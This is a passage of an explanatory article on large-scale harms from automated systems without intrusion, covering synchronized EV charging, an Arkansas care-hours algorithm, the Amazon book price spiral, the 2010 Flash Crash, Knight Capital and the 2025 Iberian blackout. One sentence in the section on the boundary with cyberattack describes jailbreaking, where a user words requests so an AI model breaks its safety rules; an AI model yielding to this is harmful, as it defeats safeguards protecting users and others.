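# Harms from automated decisions at scale that involve no intrusion or cyberattack

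## What counts as harm without intrusion

Software and automatic equipment now trade shares, protect power lines, run cloud services and decide benefit claims. These automated decision systems choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. They can cause large losses even without *intrusion*, which means gaining access to a system, or changing it, without permission. In these cases, each action looks reasonable given the information available to the system, and the damage comes from many such actions adding up or triggering one another.

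### One million car chargers

Suppose one million electric cars are plugged in overnight, each on a 7-kilowatt (kW) home charger, an ordinary size according to The Independent's *How much do EVs cost to charge at home*. Every owner has set the charger to start at 00:30, when the cheap night rate begins. At 00:30 the chargers together add 7 gigawatts (GW) of demand, although none has malfunctioned and every owner gets what they asked for. For comparison, the lowest demand on record for Britain's transmission network is 12.9 GW, in the summer of 2025, according to the *Operability Strategy Report* (2026), an annual assessment by NESO, the body that balances the British grid.

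Each charger relies on a *trust assumption*, something a system takes as true without checking. It assumes that the grid has power to spare whenever electricity is cheap. This may stop being true as the number of cars charging this way grows from a thousand to a million.

On a real night many cars would be full or away from home, so 7 GW is an upper limit, but the pattern itself is real. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Rowland found that charging spiked at 00:30, when one British supplier's cheap rate started, and dropped sharply at 05:30, when it ended. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) recorded charging in 96 households whose cars an outside company had scheduled into the cheap hours, then used the records to simulate two local networks. In the simulations, once more than about 30% of homes had an electric car, a new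 peak around 01:00 exceeded the traditional evening peak. In the worst runs it reached between 2.4 and 4 times the evening level.

Scheduling electric cars and heat pumps to minimise cost can strain a power network more than leaving them uncoordinated. Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, simulated a rural German network on which 30% of connections had an electric car and 30% a heat pump. When each device computed its own cheapest schedule, the local transformer reached 253% of its rated capacity. When the cars started charging at random times around the evening, it reached 78.5%. A central program that scheduled everything for the lowest peak reduced it to 37.9%, the same as with no cars or heat pumps. The network could therefore deliver the energy, and the overload came entirely from the timing. The 253%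 is a stress case, since the modelled heat pumps were all alike and large enough to encourage synchronisation.

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, disputes how far the effect would grow. Of the 38 simulation studies he reviewed, 34 fixed the electricity price in advance, so that a whole nation of cars could pile into the cheapest hour without making it dearer. In his own model of 100 German households, half of them with price-optimised cars, the local peak rose by 260% under fixed prices. It rose by only 5% once the extra demand fed back into the wholesale price and spread the charging out. (Both figures allow for the growth in total consumption.)

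This correction is serious, but it holds only if retailers anticipate how their customers' cars will respond and the cars are spread fairly evenly across the country. Hirth notes that, anecdotally, retailers do not yet anticipate this response. A night rate that starts at a fixed minute does not change with demand, and a model with hourly steps cannot show a jump that happens within seconds. The million-charger surge is therefore best treated as a possibility under particular tariffs, not as a forecast.

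### What a sudden surge does to a grid

Alternating current reverses direction in a regular cycle, and its *frequency* is the number of cycles per second, which is 50 in Britain. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, because the spinning generators slow down. *Voltage* is roughly the electrical pressure that drives current along a wire. It differs from place to place and drops at the far end of a heavily loaded line. In the German simulation it fell to 87% of its nominal value, below the European standard's minimum of 90%. Operators control voltage partly with *reactive power*, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. Equipment that supplies it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

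When a measurement such as voltage or frequency crosses a set limit, a protective device *trips*, meaning that it automatically disconnects equipment from the grid. A trip can save a machine from damage, but the grid loses whatever that machine was contributing. *Ride-through* is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency.

NESO warns that when fleets of batteries or car chargers change state together, grid frequency can deviate, and in extreme cases small generators on local networks may trip. Their loss would pull the frequency down further and might trip others. A chain like this, in which one action or failure changes conditions so that others follow, is called a *cascade*. It involves another trust assumption, that neighbouring equipment will stay connected. Large data centres have broken that assumption by dropping off the grid together.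 The control room does not always have warning of such a surge, because a supplier can create a low-price period, or an outside company can change the settings of thousands of devices, without reporting it in real time. The British government expects flexible demand to grow from 2.5 GW in 2025 to between 10 and 12 GW by 2030.

### Three routes to damage

The chargers illustrate one route to harm, in which many systems act alike. They share an input and their effects add up, even though no charger reacts to any other. The start of the cheap rate is a *common shock*, a single event that makes many systems act or fail together because they share a design, supplier, model or input.

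A single system can also cause widespread harm if it applies the same rule to many cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes software that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. The software worked from a health questionnaire and mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. This led to incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the scheme, whereas a human assessor with the same misunderstanding would have harmed only the people in their own caseload. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

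The remaining route to harm is through systems reacting to one another. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software reprice their listings for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, once a day. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives the arithmetic. One program charged 0.9963 times the rival's price, presumably to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.270589 times the rival's price, perhaps because its owner had no copy and planned to buy one from the competitor after a sale. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.266 (0.9963 × 1.270589), so the price doubled roughly every three days until it reached $23,698,655.93.

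Prices in such a loop grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above one, and shrink if it is below one. With the first seller's rule unchanged, any markup of more than about 0.4% by the second seller would have made prices grow this way. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing their own rule against a stable price.

The same kind of loop can move real money on a financial exchange. An *order* is an instruction to buy or sell a quantity of something, often with a limit on the price. *Liquidity* is how much can be bought or sold without moving the price much. If sellers offer 1,000 shares at $10.00 and another 1,000 at $10.50, an order to buy 500 leaves the best available price at $10.00, but an order to buy 1,500 uses up the cheaper shares and raises it to $10.50. Any program that buys when prices rise may then place its own order, which pushes the price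 up again. If other programs withdraw their offers, liquidity shrinks and each further order moves the price more.

### The boundary with cyberattack

Intent to harm and unauthorized access distinguish a cyberattack from these cases. In Arkansas, the error was an accident, and nobody gained access they were not entitled to. The booksellers intended no harm either; the price came from an unplanned interaction between two programs, neither of which was faulty.

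Deliberate deception through permitted channels is hard to classify because the intent is hostile but the access is legitimate. Hoffmann gives the example of mass reporting on TikTok, which sometimes removes a post automatically once enough users flag it, whether or not it breaks the rules. Right-wing trolls used this to take down videos by creators from minority groups. They exploited the trust assumption that a report reflects an honest judgement about the post. Spoofing on an exchange exploits a similar assumption. A trader places large orders intending to cancel them, as one did before the 2010 Flash Crash, and trading programs respond as if the orders were genuine. Such deception can be illegal without being an intrusion, because "permitted" here refers only to access.

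Security tools detect unauthorised access by looking for traces such as an unfamiliar login, a stolen password, altered code or a process with privileges it should not have. The Arkansas program ran the code its operators had installed, the booksellers' programs changed prices they were authorised to change, and the TikTok reports came in through the platform's own report button. A tool that checks only who is acting and whether they are authorised finds nothing wrong in any of the three cases. To detect a problem, it would have to assess whether the action makes sense in context, which requires knowledge of care needs, book prices or the motives of strangers.

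It is not always clear whether a harm involves intrusion. Hoffmann classes "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request so that an AI model breaks its own safety rules, as an attack on an AI system. Jailbreaking resembles a break-in because it defeats safeguards, but it also resembles the false reports on TikTok because the user only types into the ordinary input box.

### Normal accidents, structural risk and algorithmic collisions

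The idea that a system can produce disasters without anyone intending harm is older than AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. Perrow classified technologies by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see, for example because one component serves two purposes. Coupling is tight when there is little slack, so one step follows another quickly and nobody can stop the process to think.

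Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine faster than people can understand them. He called the result a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built, though it may be rare. Extra safety devices do not reliably help, because they add interactions of their own. Such systems are also hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures set in advance.

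The book price shows how much coupling matters. With one repricing a day, the loop ran for weeks, and people treated the result as a joke. Chiodo and Müller calculate that at ten repricings a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it has no units for complexity or coupling, so it is far easier to call a system complex and tightly coupled after an accident than before one.

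Writers on AI long divided its risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do wrong, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third, structural perspective: technology can do harm by changing the incentives and surroundings in which people act, even when it works as intended. By their test, the cause is structural if changing one person's or one system's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

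*Algorithmic collision* is a newer and narrower term. Chiodo and Müller use it for harmful interactions between automated systems that operate without information about each other, or whose owners do not know what else is running in the same environment. (Collusion, in which systems work together to break a rule, is a separate but related subject.) Their main argument rests on the number of possible pairs, which is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 for *N* systems, so 20 systems make 190 pairs, and doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the pairs. They conclude that making half of the systems safe would deal with about three quarters of the interactions, since one safe system is often enough to stop a loop. This reasoning fits the booksellers but not the chargers, whose effects add up, so if half of them waited for a quieter hour, the surge would fall only by half, to 3.5 GW.

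The schemes classify the same four cases differently. Hoffmann's lists six mechanisms of harm, including AI failure, misuse and "integration harm", which occurs when a working system does damage because of the setting people have placed it in. Some of the entries below are the schemes' own examples, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hoffmann | Chiodo and Müller |
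|---|---|---|---|
| Chargers switching on together | Structural | Integration harm | Collision |
| Arkansas care hours | Accident | AI failure | No collision: one system |
| The $23.7 million book | Accident or structural | Integration harm | Collision |
| False reports on TikTok | Misuse | Misuse | No collision: one system |

The book is the hardest case to classify. Its price spiral came from interaction, which seems structural, but it fails the counterfactual test because the spiral ended when one seller switched off the repricing software. The chargers pass that test, since unplugging any one of them changes nothing. However, *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reserves "systemic" harm for diffuse changes that do not stem from any single, acute event, and this excludes the chargers because their surge at 00:30 is an acute event. Perrow's theory, read strictly, covers none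 of the four cases, because a normal accident begins with several component failures, while Arkansas had one faulty program and the other three cases had no faulty component.

The labels also imply different things about blame. Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, observed that people readily blame a company for an accident with its product, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling the charger surge structural could excuse a supplier that chose to start its cheap rate for everyone in the same minute.

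Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort systems into three tiers by who is able to act, which avoids the question of blame. They wrote the report for the Australian government about language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, but the tiers suit simpler systems too. In the first tier, one organisation governs every system involved, as Arkansas did. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, as sellers on Amazon do, and the marketplace owner can step in. In the third, nobody governs the whole. For example, a single electricity supplier can stagger its own customers' chargers, but when several suppliers start their cheap rates at the same minute, none can remove the combined surge alone.

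## Official investigations of trading failures

Financial markets have the same problem as the rival electricity suppliers. Each exchange can pause its own trading, but none controls trading across all of them. Trading records are unusually good because exchanges log every trade and regulators can find out which account made it.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. According to their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the main indices had already lost more than 4% since the previous day's close when they dropped a further 5% to 6% within minutes.

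The regulators traced the trigger to trading in the E-mini, a *futures contract* whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

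This rule relies on the assumption that heavy trading means plentiful liquidity. The two go together on most days, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. If five firms buy and resell a contract within a few seconds, they add five trades to the volume without adding a buyer who wants to keep the contract.

The program's sales started the feedback. High-frequency traders (firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second) bought many of the contracts, as did other short-term traders. High-frequency traders keep few contracts for long, so they soon sold again, which added to the volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Other buyers were *arbitrageurs*, who profit from small price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices from futures to shares.

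Under the volume rule, the program sold roughly seven times as fast on 6 May as it would have at the average trading volume of the three previous days. On those days traders exchanged about 99 E-minis a second, or 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that rate, the program would have needed about 2 hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it finished in about 20 minutes.

By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's number. At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard was a simple *circuit breaker*, a rule that pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. It acted because a chain of waiting orders was about to move the price by more than the limit of six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or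 cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which reached their worst prices after it. Many small investors had left *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. These rely on another trust assumption, that somebody will be willing to buy near that level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some orders could execute for as little as a penny because dealers had left placeholder bids that they never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, and exchanges later cancelled many of the extreme trades.

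### The dispute over what caused it

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). The researchers had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, and sorted the more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded actively on the days before the crash but kept its holdings close to zero. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, market makers.

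The intermediaries could absorb few of the 75,000 contracts on sale, since together they never held more than 6,000. While prices were falling, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Traders who were probably arbitrageurs bought most of the difference.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour under pressure. They compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with changes in price, and checked whether the relationship on the three normal days still held during the crash. It held for the 16 high-frequency accounts throughout the price decline, but not for the market makers. The high-frequency accounts had always tended to buy just before the price ticked up and sell just before it ticked down, and they continued to do so.

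An unchanged trading pattern can still do damage when the market around it has changed. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further. That many contracts would have used up less than 2% of the buyers' orders that morning, but it was nearly twice as many as remained at 2:45:28. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The later abstract says only that their trading pattern did not change, which is compatible with the earlier conclusion.

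CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the selling program was too small to blame. The program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and it made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are worth taking seriously. However, they measure gross volume, which counts a contract five times if it changes hands five times. The program was very large relative to the excess of longer-term selling that Kirilenko and colleagues measured, since it sold about 35,000 contracts on the way down, roughly the same as that entire excess.

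CME's stronger point is that the program sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The same rule, still applied without regard to price, did no visible harm once buyers had returned. So the rule alone does not explain the crash, which also depended on buyers leaving the market.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, suggest why there were so few buyers. Normally a large seller of futures also indirectly reaches buyers of shares, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. They found what they call suggestive evidence that this connection broke down during the crash, which would have left the program dependent on buyers in the futures market alone.

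Five years after the crash, the American authorities brought a case against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport, accusing him of spoofing, which means placing orders he meant to cancel. When other traders and their programs see a large sell order, they lower the prices they are willing to pay. The spoofer can profit from the false price and then cancel the order.

Sarao admitted the conduct. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) gives the court's findings. On the day of the crash, he ran a spoofing program for more than four hours in total. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders on the exchange. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and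 buy orders, which regulators had already named as one of the things that led to the crash. It ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed the day of the 2010 crash at millisecond resolution. Fortune (2016) reported that they thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. They blamed market conditions combined with the large sell order and the way the seller carried it out, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

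The timing mostly supports the view that Sarao was not the main cause of the crash. He cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m., about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began. The court also found that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, and the other days are not known for crashes. His orders may have helped to scare buyers away earlier in the afternoon, but the selling program and the shortage of buyers explain more of the fall.

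### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The loss did not depend on feedback from other traders. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. When a customer placed an order, a program called SMARS split it into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. One SMARS function, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once the customer had all the shares requested. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. After that, if anything had switched Power Peg on, it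 would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new scheme for small investors' orders, due to start at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. The programmers meant to replace Power Peg with the new code. To activate the new function, they reused the *flag* (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had activated Power Peg. A technician then installed the new code on seven of the eight servers but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

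From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still had its old meaning and started Power Peg.

That server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders for each one, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. These orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per customer order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own, losing roughly $10 million a minute.

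The eighth server still applied the flag's old meaning and, without the counter, processed every order as unfilled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the flagged orders activated it there too.

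No automatic limit stopped the orders, so the damage continued until Knight stopped sending them. Most of Knight's *pre-trade controls*, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market, came before SMARS in the chain, so they examined the 212 sensible orders that went in but not the millions that came out. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop trading. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits or give any warning, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

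In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped to move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up over half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and some got a better one. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have adequate controls on the orders they send.

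### The false tariff report of 7 April 2025

The faulty input in April 2025 was a sentence of news, rather than an old flag as at Knight. This time the evidence comes from journalists instead of an official inquiry.

Shares were falling that Monday morning because of the tariffs President Trump had announced the week before. An interviewer on Fox News had asked Kevin Hassett, his economic adviser, about a 90-day pause, but Hassett did not announce one. According to PolitiFact, the distortion of his remarks appears to have started at 10:11 a.m., when an X account with nearly 700 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Two minutes later "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same words.

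At about 10:14 the television channel CNBC mentioned the claim on air, and the news agency Reuters then published it as a headline, citing CNBC. The news service Benzinga also carried it, as 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs* describes. The White House denied the report. Walter Bloomberg deleted the post, and CNBC and Reuters withdrew the story.

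Michigan Public (2025), citing Dow Jones Market Data, reported that share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, while The Journal gave a rise of nearly 6%, measured from just before the headlines. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) gave a swing of 8% in about half an hour.

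People who relied on the story assumed that someone further up the chain had checked it. The market's reaction helped turn the rumour into a news report, which made it more convincing. CNBC mentioned the claim to explain why shares were rising, although one of its anchors said the source was unclear, and Reuters then cited the broadcast. The rally ended only when the White House, the supposed source of the policy, denied the claim.

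How much of the movement automated trading caused is unknown. NBC News, in a story Axios linked to, reported that many investors use software that scans text for signals to buy or sell. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* relays a *Wall Street Journal* account in which the headlines set off high-frequency trading. Both explanations are plausible, but neither article gives trading data to measure the effect.

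The timing also does not show how much of the $2.4 trillion was due to software. Prices were already moving when CNBC took up the story, so some traders or their programs must have acted on the posts within a minute or two. But the ten-minute window begins three minutes before the first known post, so some of the $2.4 trillion may have been unrelated to the rumour. Ten minutes is also far longer than a trading program needs, and long enough for a person watching television to react. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange heard the rumour and cheered. Reliably attributing any of the $2.4 trillion to software would require account-level records like those that exist for the Flash Crash, and the records would have to show which orders a person had entered by hand.

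The reversal may have spread to cryptocurrencies too. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), a study of seven crypto market crashes, reports that the steepest one-hour fall in its April 2025 episode ended at 11:17 a.m. New York time. That hour began at about the peak of the false rally. The timing could be a coincidence, since the tariffs themselves were pushing prices down that day.

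### The crypto liquidations of 10–11 October 2025

Six months later, more tariff news set off a record wave of forced selling on crypto exchanges. Much of the trading on these exchanges is in *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders deposit only a fraction of a contract's value as collateral, so they can take positions many times larger than their deposit. This is called *leverage*.

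Suppose a buyer puts up $1,000 to take a position of 100 coins at $100 each, or $10,000 in total. Another trader takes the opposite side as the seller, so each $1 drop in the price moves $100 from the buyer to the seller.

| Price of one coin | What is left of the buyer's $1,000 | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $95 | $500 | $500 |
| $90 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $85 | −$500 | $1,500 |

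Once the buyer's remaining money falls below a required minimum, say $500, the exchange's software sells the position at whatever price the market offers, which is called a *liquidation*. If other traders are ready to pay $95, the buyer gets $500 back. If there are so few of them that the average price is $85, the loss is $1,500, which is $500 more than the buyer's $1,000. An insurance fund usually covers the missing $500 if it has enough money.

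*Auto-deleveraging* is the last resort. The software closes the buyer's position directly against the seller's at the price where the buyer's money runs out, which is $90 in this example. The seller receives $1,000 instead of $1,500, and the exchange can pay everyone it owes. But a seller who also owned 100 real coins, and had taken the position to offset any loss on them, would suddenly be exposed to every further fall in price.

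Each forced sale pushes the price down, which may bring the next trader's account below the required minimum and start a cascade. The exchange's software relies on the current price being fair and on buyers being available when it has to sell. These conditions are least likely to hold in a crash, when the software makes most of its sales.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* dates the start of the episode to 20:50 UTC on 10 October. On Hyperliquid, an exchange with public records, it reached its worst point about 25 minutes later. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reconstructs the events there from trade records and account data. The exchange closed about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging that day, with the closures concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21.

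*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimates that $2.1 billion of liquidations within 12 minutes left $304.5 million of losses that the losing traders' collateral did not cover. To fill this gap, the exchange's method took $704.6 million from profitable traders, about 2.3 times the amount needed. The paper calls the event predictable because anyone could have seen in advance how few orders would be waiting in a crisis. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, and it supports the new measure of this risk that the paper proposes.

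Much less is known about Binance, another large exchange that used auto-deleveraging that day. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), Hyperliquid publishes its rules and enough data to replay each step, but outsiders cannot fully check Binance's individual decisions. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance has also stopped publishing detailed liquidation records, so the study had to infer forced sales from indirect signs such as the number of open contracts.

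This gap matters for one common explanation of the event, which *Where does the criticality live?* calls a "collateral-depeg cascade". Some traders had put up collateral in coins designed to keep a fixed value against another asset, such as the dollar, and these coins lost that value. If an exchange prices such a coin only by trades on its own platform, a local shortage of buyers can lead it to force traders to sell, even if the coin is holding its value everywhere else. Many people believe this happened on Binance. It would be a clear case of a failed trust assumption, but the public data are too limited to show how many of the liquidations it caused.

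On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging stopped the losses from growing into a debt that the exchange could not pay. It also closed positions without selling them on the open market, so those closures did not push the price down further. The reconstructions of that evening do not show whether this is why prices stopped falling.

### Near misses and what might have happened otherwise

Investigators with good records can establish the order of events and often the mechanism. They traced the E-mini crash from account to account and Knight's loss to a single server. They find it much harder to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different.

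The cause is easiest to identify in the Knight case. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the whole event, which is convincing because everything depended on one missed server. The Flash Crash had no comparable single failure. The market was already falling, and without the selling program, other traders would have seen different prices and placed different orders. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how holdings and prices moved together, and are careful not to claim that one caused the other.

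Investigations also cannot show how often such failures happen, because an inquiry starts only after something has gone badly wrong. Knight's servers had carried the defective version of Power Peg for seven years before anything activated it. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Other firms may have had similar faults but been luckier, and regulators would have had no reason to write about them.

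The sample is tiny even for crypto, where crashes are frequent. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* covers seven crashes between 2022 and 2025, but its detailed trade records begin in May 2025, so the forced sales are directly observable in only one. To estimate how likely a failure is, researchers would also need to count the days when the same programs ran without one.

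## Official investigations of power-grid failures

Automatic equipment on a power grid, like that on an exchange, acts within a fraction of a second, long before anyone in a control room can respond. But investigators of grid failures have poorer records than those who investigate exchanges, because some power plants do not record why their protection systems disconnected them.

In Spain and Portugal in 2025, power plants disconnected one after another until the whole grid collapsed. Large groups of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected at the same time in 2024 and 2026, but the grid kept running.

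### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel. However, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* also lists one member from Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission network, and three from the Spanish regulator. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

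The expert panel on the 28 April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal published its final report in March 2026. It found many interacting causes rather than a single one, and left questions of liability to national authorities. In a briefing for journalists, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel called the blackout Europe's first from *overvoltage* (voltage that is too high).

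Many power plants help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power (measured in megavars, or Mvar). If the voltage still rises too far, an *overvoltage relay* disconnects the plant from the grid. The plant then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further at neighbouring plants, and their relays may disconnect them too.

Transmission lines also affect voltage. A live line produces reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current it carries. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power but produces about the same amount. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage. In North Macedonia, they raised it above the normal limit at some substations when demand was low, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026).

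### From oscillations to high voltage

Shortly after noon on 28 April, power, voltage and frequency began to swing. In the first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, each swing took about 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this episode to converters (the electronic equipment that connects solar plants, for example, to the grid) in one area of southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, each swing took about five seconds, and the grids of large areas of continental Europe swung against one another.

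Operators in Spain and France responded to the swings under a protocol they had agreed in advance. They reduced Spain's exports, reconnected lines inside Spain and set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. The swings died down, but the voltage rose because less power was now flowing through more lines in Spain, so many lines carried less current and absorbed less reactive power.

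The swings also reduced Spain's ability to lower its grid voltage, which it does partly with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of these coils because the voltage was at times too low during the swings. Staff switch the coils manually, and each switch takes time to decide on and carry out. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time.

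The grid did not look close to collapse at that moment. The swings had subsided, and the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was below 420 kV, the normal upper limit in most of Europe.

### The fixed ratio

Many of Spain's large renewable plants ran at a fixed *power factor*, which means that the reactive power they absorbed was always the same fraction of the active power they generated. Active power, *P*, is the part that does useful work. If *Q* is the reactive power, then

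power factor = *P* / √(*P*² + *Q*²)

At a power factor of 0.98, *Q* is 0.203 × *P*, so when a plant cuts its output by 1,000 MW, it also stops absorbing about 203 Mvar. It does so even if the voltage is already too high and rising. A plant in *voltage control* mode would instead absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that this removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption. Spanish rules did not limit how fast such plants could change their output. The panel compared some of these changes to the sudden effect of switching equipment on or off.

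Smaller installations added to the problem. About 208 MW of wind and solar power on local networks ramped down quickly or disconnected, for reasons still unknown. Local networks also drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid, partly because high voltage had tripped rooftop solar systems and the buildings under them drew grid power instead. This changed power flows across the country and left some transmission lines even more lightly loaded.

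### Twenty-seven seconds

The first large trip came at 12:32:57, and the last link to the rest of Europe was gone 27 seconds later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
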